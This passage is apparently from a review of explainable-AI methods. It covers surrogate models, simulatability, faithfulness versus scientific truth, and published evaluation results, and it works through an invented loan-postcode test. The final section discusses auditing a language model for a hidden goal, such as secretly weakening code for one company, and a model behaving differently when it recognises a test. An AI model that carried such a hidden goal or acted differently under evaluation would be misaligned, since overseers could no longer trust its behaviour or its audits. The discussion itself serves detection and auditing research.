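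A surrogate could pass the elimination rule and still not be causally useful. The film review contains both "awful" and "dreadful", and either word is enough for f to label it negative. A surrogate that names only "awful" passes, because f still labels the review negative whichever of the other words someone removes. A reader would expect deleting "awful" to change the label, but it wouldn't. A rule for causal usefulness must also check that removing the named features changes the decision.

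Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP probably distort some factors that make a difference. One remedy is to use several methods together, as chemists use two incompatible models of the chemical bond for different purposes. This offers some protection against manipulation, because attacks designed for LIME did not work on SHAP. But it also requires a rule for combining conflicting explanations, and Sullivan cites evidence that seeing several explanations at once can confuse users. The approach seems better suited to engineers than to people affected by a decision.

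### Páez's comparison with toy models

Páez defends very simple surrogates, such as short decision trees, but rejects the claim that they are minimalist idealisations. A minimalist model must identify the factors that made the difference, but many different surrogates can be equally accurate. Surrogates also differ from simplifications that scientists make until computers improve, because adding the missing detail back would eventually reproduce the original model, f. Páez instead compares them with toy models in science, which people value as tools for reasoning.

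The argument from multiplicity is weaker than it looks, because Páez supports it with a remark by Letham and colleagues about models fitted to data, where many rule lists may predict strokes equally well. A surrogate has a definite target, the model f, and a researcher can investigate whether f uses a particular feature by changing that feature and running f.

Two of Páez's three main examples, the stroke rules and the bail checklist, are also not surrogates in the sense used here. Their builders fitted them to records of patients and defendants rather than to the outputs of an f, so they are better evidence for Rudin's alternative than for surrogates. The third, the diabetes tree of Bastani and colleagues, was fitted to the outputs of an f.

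Páez holds that understanding a system means being able to draw correct what-if inferences about it, and that a feeling of having understood doesn't count. Evaluators can check for this ability by watching what a person does. Páez therefore requires that a toy surrogate approximate f reasonably well and that user studies confirm that people can interpret it.

### Testing whether people can predict the model

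Researchers call the corresponding property simulatability. An AI model is simulatable, given a surrogate, if a person who has studied the surrogate can predict what the model will do. In a forward test, the person predicts f's output on a new input. In a counterfactual test, the person sees an input with f's output, then predicts the output after a stated change. The benefit of g is the difference it makes:

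$$\Pr[\text{correct prediction of } f \text{ with } g]-\Pr[\text{correct prediction of } f \text{ without } g]$$

The comparison group is essential because a person who always gives f's most common answer can score well without learning anything. The explanation must also not reveal the answer. If a tester shows the explanation of the same case the person has to predict, words such as "awful" give them the label.

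Few researchers test explanations on people at all. Páez cites a 2021 survey by Keane and colleagues that found user studies in only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations.

Madsen and colleagues (2026) tested the concept labels behind Steerling-8B on people, using 100 concepts. Nine annotators saw lists of words that are unusually common in texts about a concept, but not the concept's label, then named the concept and rated how recognisable it was. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of the 303 responses, a borderline one in 27%, and noise in 17%. Eight annotators then rated competing names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. The machine-written labels did about as well as, or better than, names written by other people, and both did far better than labels borrowed from neighbouring concepts.

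This carefully tests whether the labels fit the texts, but it doesn't test simulatability, since nobody had to predict the model's behaviour. It doesn't test the model's internal directions either, because the researchers built the list of concepts before training the model. They checked those directions separately by having a language model compare each label with the words its direction promotes. Its ratings averaged 3.77 out of 5.

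Bastani and colleagues came closer to a simulatability test with their diabetes tree. They asked people to work out counterfactuals and identify high-risk groups of patients, using either the tree or a list of rules. People answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with the tree than with the rules.

In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal ran forward and counterfactual tests of five explanation methods on text and tables. They found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME helped people predict the outputs of classifiers of tabular data, and a method based on typical examples helped in counterfactual tests. People's ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict how much it helped them, so a satisfaction survey can't replace a prediction test.

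People who can predict a model's output don't necessarily use the model well. In experiments that Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published in 2021, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and some participants saw its coefficients while others saw only its predictions. Those who saw a two-feature model with its coefficients were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who could see the coefficients were also worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake, and the researchers suspected that the extra information overloaded them.

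Explanations can also make people more trusting without making them more accurate. Sullivan cites 2020 work in which Lakkaraju and Bastani used misleading explanations to manipulate people's trust in a black box. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied people who worked with an AI system about as accurate as they were. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendations, right or wrong, and did not improve the joint accuracy of person and system.

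People can accept an AI system's advice more often without becoming more accurate. Suppose a person and an AI system each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 64% of cases. They disagree in 32%, and each is right in half of those. If the person switches to the system's answer in a random share of the disagreements, the final answer is right $64\%+16\%=80\%$ of the time, whatever the share. To raise accuracy, an explanation has to make people accept correct advice more often than wrong advice.

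## From the AI model to the world

Scientists often study an AI model f to learn about whatever f predicts, such as a disease or a protein. A surrogate g can describe f correctly and still mislead them about the disease, because f may be wrong about it or right for reasons unrelated to how the disease works.

### The rectangle outside the training range

The rectangle forest, trained on sides between 1 and 10, never returns more than 100, even for a 20 by 20 rectangle, whose true area is 400.

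| | Output for 20 by 20 | Distance from the forest's output | Distance from the true area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | just under 100 | 0 | about 300 |
| Formula "side × side" | 400 | about 300 | 0 |
| Tree with 4 leaves | 60.1 | about 40 | about 340 |
| Tree with 16 leaves | 78.8 | about 21 | about 321 |

The formula describes the rectangle correctly but not the forest, while the trees roughly match the forest but describe the rectangle badly. Adding leaves can bring a tree's answer up to the forest's, but cannot make it more accurate about the rectangle than the forest is.

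This conflict arises wherever f is wrong. Let $w(x)$ be the true value for input $x$. Then

$$|g(x)-f(x)|\;\ge\;|f(x)-w(x)|-|g(x)-w(x)|$$

The right-hand side is how much closer g is to the truth than f, so a surrogate that is closer by 300 must differ from f by at least 300. Pion-Tonachini and colleagues hoped in 2021 for surrogates that extrapolate better than the models they came from. Such a surrogate would be less faithful to f, at least outside the training range, but more accurate about the world.

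They would probably accept that drawback, because their aim is science. They distinguish generalisation, good performance on new data of the same kind as the training data, from extrapolation, good performance on data of a fundamentally different kind. Early astronomers fitted the motions of the planets with epicycles, circles that move along other circles. The fits were excellent, but astronomers had to keep adding circles to match new observations, whereas Newton's laws held far beyond the data they were based on.

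The formula is unsuitable for someone who has to manage the forest itself. Suppose a flooring company uses the forest to bill customers by the square metre. A customer with a 20-by-20-metre room would receive 400 square metres of flooring but pay for fewer than 100. An engineer who reads either tree can see that bills stop rising once both sides are long, whereas the formula would lead the engineer to expect every bill to be correct.

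### A surrogate that lost the network's advantage

A surrogate fitted to f can also be less accurate than a simple model that ignores f. In *Faithful to What?*, a linear surrogate for a neural network that predicts medical insurance costs matched the network's predictions with an $R^2$ of 0.92. Against the actual costs, the network had an $R^2$ of 0.87, an ordinary linear regression fitted directly to the costs had 0.78, and the surrogate had 0.67.

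A surrogate with an $R^2$ of 0.92 leaves 8% of the variation in the network's outputs unexplained. The network outperformed the linear regression by 9 points, so a surrogate could lose nearly all of that advantage and still appear to match the network well.

*Faithful to What?* attributes the surrogate's poor score to the non-linear parts of the network, which a linear model can't copy. That explains why the surrogate did worse than the network, but not why it did worse than the regression, which is also linear. If the network had returned the exact average cost for every combination of inputs, the best linear fit to its outputs would, with enough data, have matched the best linear fit to the costs. The surrogate probably copied some of the network's systematic errors, but the paper gives no margin of error for these figures, so the result may partly reflect a small sample. In either case,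 someone who wants a linear account of insurance costs should fit it directly to the costs.

In the same paper's experiment on Californian house prices, where both models learned only from middle-income districts, the surrogate extrapolated better than the network in one direction and worse in the other. The table gives their typical error (root mean squared error) against actual prices:

| Districts | Network | Surrogate | $R^2$ of surrogate against network |
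|---|---|---|---|
| Middle incomes | 0.519 | 0.718 | about 0.65 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.548 | 0.676 | 0.289 |
| Highest 10% | 0.927 | 0.841 | about 0.65 |

The surrogate matched the network equally well in middle-income and high-income districts, but it was much less accurate than the network in one group and more accurate in the other. Detecting this difference required comparing both models' predictions with actual prices, because the fidelity score measures only how closely the surrogate matches the network.

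### Equations drawn from a graph neural network

The best-known success for the 2021 programme came a year before it. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, used graph neural networks, which treat a system as a set of objects with links between them. In a simple version for moving bodies, a small network $\varphi$ computes a "message" for each pair, and another network $\psi$ turns the sum of a body's messages into its predicted acceleration:

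$$\hat a_i=\psi\Big(x_i,\;\sum_{j\neq i}\varphi(x_i,x_j)\Big)$$

where $x_i$ lists the properties of body $i$, such as its mass and position. Cranmer and colleagues encouraged the network to use few numbers in its internal representations. They then applied symbolic regression, a search for short formulas that fit a set of numbers, to components of the trained network. A component such as $\varphi$ has far fewer inputs than the whole network, which makes the search easier.

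The method recovered known force laws and Hamiltonians, which are formulas for a system's energy. It also used a detailed dark matter simulation to produce a new formula that predicts the concentration of dark matter from the masses of nearby structures. The formulas were more accurate than the network on data unlike the training data, so they must have disagreed with it there.

Physicists already knew the correct force laws and could check the results against them, but only the simulation supported the dark matter formula. Whether the formula also holds for real galaxies depends on how well the simulation represents them, and only astronomical observations can show that.

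The network's design also helped, because adding up one message per pair mirrors how forces on a body add up in Newtonian mechanics. Kieval argues in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that such choices matter a great deal. Scientists have no agreed way to interpret the parts of a generic network as representing parts of the target. If theory guided the design, they have some reason to think that the trained network tracks real structure, though later evidence can overturn that conclusion. Kieval's example is AlphaFold2, a protein model. Distances between amino acids must obey the rule that no side of a triangle can be longer than the other two combined, and AlphaFold2's designers built this rule into the network.

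### The gap between a faithful explanation and a fact about the world

In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation of it do not together justify a claim about how a phenomenon works. They also argue that making the model more reliable or the explanation more faithful would not help.

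A reliability check compares f's predictions with what happened, while a faithfulness check compares g with f. The scientist wants to know the structure of the phenomenon, by which Oh and Jin mean its causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation. Their central premise is that neither check takes that structure as an input. If two possible worlds produced the same outcomes by different means, each check would give the same result in both worlds, so no combination of the results could show which world is real.

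In a 2021 study, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images, but saliency maps showed that they relied partly on laterality markers, the labels that distinguish left from right on an X-ray. The researchers confirmed this by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The markers predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and at new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance. The maps highlighted a marker in the same way they would highlight a cloudy patch of lung, so the researchers needed some knowledge of radiology to recognize that the markers were irrelevant to the disease.

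Testing at new hospitals exposed the markers, but it can't expose a misleading feature that accompanies the disease everywhere. Oh and Jin suggest that the position of the patient's body may be such a feature, since part of it had the same relation to the diagnosis in both of the study's datasets. If that held for every available patient, a network that used position would make the same predictions as one that used signs of disease. Their predictions would differ only for a sick patient in a healthy patient's position. Researchers would have to edit an image to create that case, or look for a ward where staff place everyone in the same position.

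The gap remains even if f gives the correct output for every possible input. Suppose a sealed machine adds three numbers by computing $x+y$ and then adding $z$, while f computes $y+z$ and then adds $x$. Their outputs always match. A faithful surrogate correctly shows that f starts with $y+z$, but a scientist who concludes that the machine does too is wrong.

### Testing the premise

The premise holds for ordinary validation, in which researchers compare predictions with records of what happened. It is less secure when the records come from experiments. Oh and Jin count counterfactual organisation as part of structure, and a model that correctly predicts what happens when someone changes a phenomenon's inputs has captured some of that organisation. Let $\Delta_t w$ be the effect of a change $t$ on the phenomenon itself. Then

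$$|\Delta_t g-\Delta_t w|\;\le\;|\Delta_t g-\Delta_t f|+|\Delta_t f-\Delta_t w|$$

If g predicts f's response to within 0.02, and experiments show that f predicts the phenomenon's response to within 0.03, then g predicts the phenomenon's response to within 0.05. Causal usefulness can therefore carry over from the model to the world if someone has done the experiments. Oh and Jin already list interventions on the phenomenon among the outside evidence that scientists need, so the dispute may only be about whether such experiments count as a reliability check. The inequality does not cover internal steps, such as which pair of numbers the machine adds first.

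A reliable model and a faithful explanation support a belief about a phenomenon's structure to the extent that models pass these tests more often when they share that structure. One supporting argument for denying this is that a scientist could have a perfectly reliable model and a perfectly faithful explanation and still believe something false about the structure, so the two can't justify the belief even when it is true. This argument is too strong, because it would also imply that a medical test that is occasionally positive for a healthy person could never be evidence of disease.

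Suppose that 10% of candidate models share it, and that half of those hold up at new hospitals, compared with 5% of the rest. The probability that a model which holds up shares the structure is then

$$\frac{0.1\times0.5}{0.1\times0.5+0.9\times0.05}\approx 0.53$$

Reliability has raised the probability from 10% to 53%, so Oh and Jin go too far when they write that perfect reliability and faithfulness leave the structural question "exactly where it stood". Their main conclusion still holds, because the 10%, 50% and 5% have to come from knowledge about hospitals, diseases and networks, not from the two checks.

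Some philosophers think that predictive success is strong evidence of shared structure. According to the "no miracles" argument, the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least approximately true. *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?* (2024) argues that if this argument is sound, a parallel one holds for systems such as AlphaFold2. A philosopher who had defended the parallel argument raised two doubts about it in a later talk, *What's hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?*, and proposed a new version. The X-ray networks show why caution is sensible, since they succeeded on held-out images by relying on the source of the images.

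Another reply is that researchers can build the phenomenon's structure into f, so that a faithful explanation of f has to describe that structure. Oh and Jin answer that the structure then comes from the researchers' assumptions, and that the model can still vary in any detail the assumptions leave open. The graph networks illustrate both points. Their designers assumed that pairwise influences add up, so finding this in the trained network would not confirm the assumption. They did not build in the formula for the force, so the network had to learn it, and the researchers could be sure the learned formula was right only because physicists had established the law by other means.

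### The link between model and target

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting a model to its target. Sullivan's main example is Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation, which has two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. A coin moves to an empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves the board is segregated, even though a coin stays where it is when as few as 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind.

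This is a how-possibly explanation, showing that mild preferences could produce segregation without institutional racism. A how-actually explanation would show that they did produce it in real cities, which requires evidence about why people move. Researchers gathered such evidence years later, and it gave the model limited support. The model explains segregation equally well whether someone runs it with coins or on a computer, so Sullivan argues that a model can explain something even when its inner workings are unknown.

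Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are equally hard to read:

- One identifies melanoma from photographs of skin. Its link to the disease is strong, because doctors already know that a mole's appearance is a sign of cancer.
- Deep Patient predicts dozens of diseases from medical records. It did unexpectedly badly on diabetes without complications. The researchers suspected that this was because screening is part of routine check-ups, so having had the test reveals little. That suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests.
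- A third predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Its developers offered it as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but it drew on grooming and on conventions for profile pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones.

Sullivan concludes that link uncertainty limits understanding more than opacity does. Faithful explanations are still useful, because people need to know which features a network uses before they can look for evidence about them. An explanation that reveals a reliance on grooming, for example, can show that a link is missing. Sullivan accepts that saliency maps can help in this way, by helping researchers reject an unsuitable model.

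A strong link may not be enough either. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, point out that AlphaFold2 rests on a large amount of good evidence about proteins, but its predictions of their final shapes don't explain how they fold. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, calls this problem "mechanism uncertainty", where a network may have learned a real dependency in the world but nobody knows its causes. Jensen would treat such networks as phenomenological models, which are grounded in observation but leave the mechanism open, and thinks that Sullivan overstates how much they explain. This description fits AlphaFold2 well, since its link is strong for protein shapes but weak for the folding process.

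Reliabilists, such as the philosopher Juan Durán, reply that people can be justified in believing the output of a reliable process without knowing why it works. Oh and Jin accept this for predictions. For example, a dermatologist can reasonably order a biopsy because a reliable network flagged a mole. But Oh and Jin deny that this justification extends to claims about mechanism.

The history of scurvy, which Boge and Mosig recount, shows why the difference matters. James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cured the disease, and the British navy began to issue them daily in 1797. For more than a century the remedy sometimes failed without explanation. The navy had replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes, and boiling the juice or storing it in copper made it much less effective. The rule "citrus cures scurvy" was reliable under the original conditions, but nobody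 knew which changes would make it fail until vitamin C was discovered.

Oh and Jin therefore allow explanations of AI models to suggest how-possibly hypotheses about the world, but not to establish how-actually ones. They add that even a how-possibly hypothesis needs some outside support before scientists should take it seriously. It should fit existing theory, agree with evidence from systems scientists already understand, or be empirically testable.

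### Hypotheses that researchers checked in the laboratory

Boge and Mosig want scientists to treat an explanation drawn from an AI model like any other scientific explanation. It should yield a prediction that could turn out false, preferably one that rival explanations contradict. In their cases from biology and medicine, the outside evidence confirmed different things.

In 2022, Schuhmacher and colleagues trained a network to recognise images of tissue that contained tumours. The regions highlighted in its activation maps could have been tumour or merely bright pixels, so the researchers compared the maps with tissue stained with hematoxylin and eosin, dyes that pathologists use to identify tumours. The maps matched the staining, which confirmed that the network responded to tumour but revealed nothing new about cancer.

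Another network distinguished two kinds of tumour, and one of its heat maps highlighted areas rich in mucus. This agreed with what biologists already knew about how one of them develops. Boge and Mosig observe that researchers relied almost entirely on the existing theory to interpret the map. The agreement was therefore not an independent test of the theory.

Their strongest case is about drugs. In 2021, Feldmann and colleagues trained random forests to distinguish compounds that act on two proteins from compounds that act on only one. They used Shapley values to find the groups of atoms that mattered most to the predictions. For one pair of proteins, monoamine oxidase B and the adenosine A2A receptor, the highlighted atoms formed the structure of caffeine. This suggested a hypothesis about chemistry, that a caffeine core causes a compound to act on both proteins.

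A few compounds in the data contained the caffeine core but acted on only one protein, and the forests misclassified almost all of them. These errors are good evidence that the forests relied on the core, which supports the explanation as an account of f. But the compounds are also evidence that the core is not enough to make a compound act on both proteins, so the simplest version of the explanation is weaker as an account of the world.

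The outside evidence came from a 2008 laboratory study by Pretorius and colleagues, which found that a class of caffeine derivatives, clearly distinct from the molecules in the forests' data, acted on both proteins. Boge and Mosig go too far in concluding that a connection with caffeine is the only reasonable explanation left. The experiment was 13 years older than the model, and Feldmann and colleagues found it by searching the literature for studies that bore on their hypothesis, so it did not test a prediction made in advance. The 2008 molecules were also variants of a single compound, caffeine with a particular side chain, and the side chain may have contributed to the effect.

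The laboratory results therefore confirm that some other molecules with a caffeine core act on both proteins, but not that the core is the cause. Boge and Mosig describe two ways to test whether it is. Chemists could alter the core, where the chemistry allows it, and see whether the compound still acts on both proteins. Or they could collect a large and varied group of compounds with the core and a similarly varied group without it, and compare how often the compounds in each group act on both proteins.

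## How current methods fare against the standards

*Unifying VXAI* is the fullest record of how researchers test explanations. Its literature search ended in January 2025. The reviewers searched three databases for surveys, then followed the references back to the papers that had introduced each measure. They considered 1,459 papers, screened the full text of 866 and kept 362. They left out tests on people. They also left out papers that only applied an existing measure, so their counts show how many papers proposed or adapted a measure, not how often researchers use it.

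### What researchers measure

The reviewers sorted the measures into 41 groups and classified each by the quality it tests, the type of explanation it suits and how much it interferes with f. The qualities range from brevity and speed to fidelity, which they define as reflecting the model's true reasoning. More groups test fidelity than any other quality, 18 directly and three in part.

For trees, rule lists and other readable surrogates, 34 of the papers measure fidelity by comparing outputs. Another three explain g and f with the same method and compare the results, for instance by checking whether SHAP ranks the same features highest for both. Only one, by Pornprasit and colleagues in 2021, uses a surrogate's rules to predict the effect of a change. They altered inputs so that a rule's conditions no longer held, then checked whether f's output changed.

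Causal tests are much more common for attributions than for surrogate models, with 75 papers on deleting or keeping the features that an explanation ranks highest. A researcher will therefore find many ready-made causal tests for a LIME fit presented as a bar chart, but very few for the same fit presented as a surrogate model.

The largest group, with 119 papers, compares explanations with a known correct answer. In 69 of these papers, the "correct" answer is what a person would have highlighted. If an AI system recognises boats by the water around them, an explanation that correctly highlights the water will get a low score by that standard. None of the measures that need a known answer had been adapted to surrogate models, perhaps because several surrogates can be equally correct.

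The reviewers also found that few measures come with a threshold for a good score. Only two of the 41 groups had been used on explanations written in ordinary language. Many surrogates are built by minimising the same disagreement that their builders later report, so the reported disagreement is a weaker test.

### Verdicts on eight kinds of surrogate

In the table, "mixed" means results conflict or studies meet only part of the standard. Builders meet the stated purpose and stated uncertainty standards by reporting that information, so in those columns "tested and met" means the main studies report it and "rarely tested" means few do. The verdicts are judgements about published evidence, and a single good experiment could change some of them.

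| | Stated purpose | Agreement on new cases | Domain of validity | Predictions under intervention | Comparison with rivals | Checks on the procedure | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local linear fits | rarely tested | mixed | tested and failed | mixed | mixed | mixed | rarely tested |
| SHAP | rarely tested | rarely tested | rarely tested | tested and failed | mixed | mixed | rarely tested |
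| Global trees and rules | rarely tested | mixed | rarely tested | rarely tested | mixed | rarely tested | rarely tested |
| Concept-based explanations | rarely tested | mixed | rarely tested | rarely tested | tested and failed | tested and failed | rarely tested |
| Circuits | rarely tested | tested and met | mixed | mixed | mixed | mixed | rarely tested |
| Replacement models | rarely tested | tested and failed | mixed | mixed | mixed | mixed | rarely tested |
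| Text descriptions of activations | mixed | mixed | mixed | mixed | mixed | mixed | mixed |
| Open stand-ins for closed models | mixed | mixed | mixed | mixed | mixed | mixed | tested and met |

No method is rated "tested and met" for predictions under intervention. SHAP fails on small changes to a feature, where Bilodeau and colleagues found that common attribution methods perform close to random guessing. In the malnutrition audit, deleting SHAP's top features changed a network's output, but the audit didn't compare this with deleting random features, so it doesn't count as a pass. Local linear fits are rated "mixed" because LIME helped people predict the output of classifiers of tabular data.

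LIME-style local linear fits fail the domain-of-validity standard when they cover wide neighbourhoods. Such a fit is supposed to hold near one input, but Burger found the largest errors there. A builder could meet this standard by choosing and testing a narrower neighbourhood.

Trees and rules are rated only "mixed" for agreement because matching the original model closely can require a tree too large to read. Concept-based explanations fail two standards. Random concepts recovered the original model's predictions nearly as well as meaningful ones did, and on images with known content, the concept scores often did not match the concepts they were named for.

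Circuits meet the agreement standard on narrow tasks, where small circuits have reproduced a network's answers on new prompts. This shows only that the outputs agree, and several different circuits can achieve that agreement.

Replacement models fail on agreement because the full copy of an 18-layer model often chose a different next token from the original. Their features also vary in how well they control the original model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tried to change which verb GPT-2 preferred by copying five features from one prompt to another. Features from a standard autoencoder succeeded on none of 512 prompts, the same result as random features. A version that routes one dominant direction of the activations around the autoencoder succeeded on an average of 7.1% of prompts across three random seeds, with rates ranging from 2.0% to 15.2%.

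The evidence is most varied for text descriptions. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested them by asking Qwen3-8B, a small open model, questions with known answers about a blog author's age group, an essay writer's native language or the period of a book. The model received either the text or descriptions of four to eight of its own activations from reading the text. It answered more accurately from the descriptions with almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question. The descriptions therefore carry information that the model has but doesn't report when asked.

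The descriptions were less useful for showing why the model gave an answer. Bazzani and Mossing marked a wrong option in a multiple-choice question as if it were correct, then removed this hint to see whether it had caused the model's error. A judge tried to determine from a description whether the hint was the cause. The judge's success stopped improving after the first fifth of the autoencoder's training, and changes to the method didn't help. Scores for identifying a book's period and for naming a plausible technique behind a mathematical answer fell after that point, even though reconstruction kept improving. A developer who trains until reconstruction is best may therefore get a worse auditing tool.

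*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports similarly mixed results. Three tools that read activations were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. When an edit did change the behaviour, the text descriptions explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases. Yet tools of this kind clearly helped in auditing games, in which researchers train a flaw into a model and auditors try to find it.

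Open stand-ins are rated "mixed" for domain of validity because agreement depends heavily on the task. The models that Chlenski and colleagues compared agreed far less on WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, than on yes-or-no questions. The median $r^2$ on WinoGrande was only 0.224 for log-odds and 0.152 for the effects of deletion. The only "tested and met" rating for uncertainty comes from the same study, which reports intervals from 1,000 resamplings of the prompts, a floor from shuffled effects and a ceiling from repeated measurements.

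### An illustration: postcodes and loan refusals

In this invented example, a lender wants to know whether refusals by its loan model, f, depend on the applicant's postcode. Its analysts can answer this without a surrogate by changing the postcode on real applications and rerunning f. But complaints staff can't run f, and the lender wants them to recognise applicants whose postcode changed the outcome. The analysts therefore fit a 12-leaf decision tree, g, to f's outputs. Postcode appears in one branch, which covers low-income applicants who recently changed jobs.

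Before testing g, they write down the context of use:

- Question: which refused applicants would f have approved if only their postcode had been different?
- Users: complaints staff with a printed copy of the tree.
- Role: a person reviews the application of anyone whom g flags. For everyone else, the refusal stands.

Nobody checks the applicants whom g misses, so g has high influence. A miss can mean that someone loses a loan, while a false alarm only takes up staff time. The lender therefore sets its thresholds before the test and makes them stricter for misses than for false alarms.

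The evaluation distribution is last year's refusals, excluding the applications used to fit g. The analysts draw 5,000 of these refusals at random. They also draw a sample of approvals, but only to check ordinary agreement.

For each refusal, the analysts replace the postcode 100 times, keep income and every other entry the same, and run f and g on each version. Incomes differ between postcodes, so changing both would not show which one f had used. Figures that the lender's software derives from the postcode, such as local house prices, change with it. The analysts use only postcodes from which someone with a similar income has applied, so the combinations are plausible. Madsen and colleagues' definition of faithfulness requires an explanation to predict the effects of a stated family of interventions within a tolerance. It also includes a related condition, that the model's training must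 have covered the altered states.

A refusal counts as postcode-sensitive if f approves at least one of the 100 versions. Fewer replacements would miss more of these refusals. If one postcode in 20 would lead to approval, 20 random replacements include such a postcode 64% of the time, and 100 include one 99.4% of the time.

A tree's score is the share of sensitive refusals it flags minus the share of other refusals it flags. A tree might score well by flagging borderline applicants, whatever model it was fitted to. As a random-model control, the analysts shuffle the repayment outcomes in the training data, train 20 models with the same design as f on the shuffled data, fit a tree to each, and test those trees on f.

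Another control uses a copy of f that receives the same postcode for everyone. The analysts fit a tree to the copy's outputs, using data that still contains the real postcodes. Those postcodes can't affect the copy's outputs, so a tree that relies on them is using them as a substitute for income or another variable.

The analysts report 95% intervals. If g flags a share $\hat p$ of $n$ sensitive refusals, the interval is

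$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

Here $n$ counts applicants, not altered applications, because 100 versions of one application are not independent. Chlenski and colleagues dealt with the same problem by resampling whole prompts to compute their intervals.

| Test | Result that would reject g | Invented result |
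|---|---|---|
| Agreement with f on new approvals and refusals | Below 95% for either | 97% and 96% |
| Sensitive refusals that g flags | Interval extends below 90% | 558 of 600, or 93% (91–95%) |
| The same, for each type of employment | Interval extends below 80% (rejects g for that group) | Self-employed: 41 of 60, or 68% (56–79%); other groups pass |
| Flagged refusals that are sensitive | Below 50% | 558 of 837, or 67% |
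| A simple rival that flags 837 people from the postcodes with the lowest approval rates | Rival comes within 10 points of g | 410 of 600, or 68% |
| Trees fitted to 20 random models | Any tree scores as high as g | g 0.87, best random tree 0.21 |
| Tree fitted to the copy with a constant postcode | It predicts a postcode effect for over 1% of refusals | 0.4% |

The answer to the lender's original question is yes, because 600 of 5,000 refusals (12%) depend on the postcode. The tree g passes overall but fails for self-employed applicants, so under the rule set in advance, staff can't use it for that group. A person must review all refusals of self-employed applicants until the analysts have a better surrogate. The analysts must test the new surrogate on fresh refusals, because they will have used the current ones to improve it.

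Sample size can decide the outcome. If the sample had contained only 200 sensitive refusals and g had flagged 93% of them, the interval would have been 89–96%, and the lender would have had to reject g for everyone.

The test covers only f's use of the postcode entry and the figures derived from it. If f also relies on which branch the applicant visited, it could treat neighbourhoods differently through that entry. The test would miss this because the branch entry stays the same when the postcode changes.

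### Changing the plan to look for a hidden goal

Suppose a developer wants to use text descriptions of a language model's activations to learn whether the model has a hidden goal, such as weakening the security of code it writes for one company. Unlike the lender, who could sample the cases that mattered, the developer may never have sampled a prompt that triggers the behaviour.

Random sampling gives limited reassurance that a model lacks a particular behaviour. If none of a million sampled prompts triggers the behaviour, then with 95% confidence fewer than about three in a million prompts from the same distribution would trigger it. A model that answers 100 million such prompts a day could still show the behaviour about 300 times daily. The bound also fails if real users write different prompts or if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Output agreement helps little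 here, because a surrogate that described f as an ordinary helpful model would match f's outputs on every sampled prompt.

The developer tests the method on models whose goals are known. Researchers could train hidden goals into 30 copies of the model, leave another 30 unaltered, and give all 60 to auditors who don't know which are which. If the auditors find all 30 goals, the developer can be 95% confident that the method finds at least 90% of goals like these. The unaltered copies show how often the method reports a goal that isn't there. The developer sets limits in advance on the rates of missed goals and false reports, and rejects the method if it exceeds either.

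Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a test of this kind on one deliberately misaligned model. Automated auditors with access to text descriptions found the root cause of the model's behaviour more often than auditors without them, and could do so without seeing the training data behind it. But success on planted goals may not carry over to other uses. The tools in *Would this change your answer?* helped with flaws that researchers had trained in narrowly, perhaps because narrow training leaves unusually clear traces, but they did not help predict the effect of ordinary prompt edits. The developer should also test the exact version of the tool that the audit will use, since Bazzani and Mossing found that further training can make a tool worse.

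*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) sets the chance level for reconstruction by comparing each reconstruction with activations it did not come from. A similar control can test the descriptions. If descriptions of unrelated prompts mention a plan to weaken code as often as descriptions of the prompt being studied, the mention is not evidence of a goal.

The developer now intervenes on the internal states of f instead of the input. If a description links a state to the hidden goal, the developer strengthens that state on ordinary coding prompts and predicts that weaknesses will appear. The developer then removes the state on prompts where the behaviour occurs, and compares the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions. Restoring the removed information should bring the behaviour back. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) notes that an earlier method, amnesic probing,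 already used both the comparison with random directions and the restoration test.

The thresholds should apply to the model's behaviour rather than to how closely its activations match a prediction. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) describes edits to a model's activations meant to imitate the effect of adding a suggestion to the prompt. Edits trained to reproduce the activations transferred the changed behaviour less effectively than edits trained to reproduce the outputs.

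Strengthening an internal state can substitute for a trigger that nobody has found, but it can also push f into a state that no prompt would produce. The developer therefore has to look for a prompt that produces the behaviour without any internal change. If f writes insecure code for one company and secure code when only the company's name is different, that confirms the behaviour. If the search finds nothing, the developer can report only that a method with a known success rate on planted goals found no similar goal in the prompts and states it examined.
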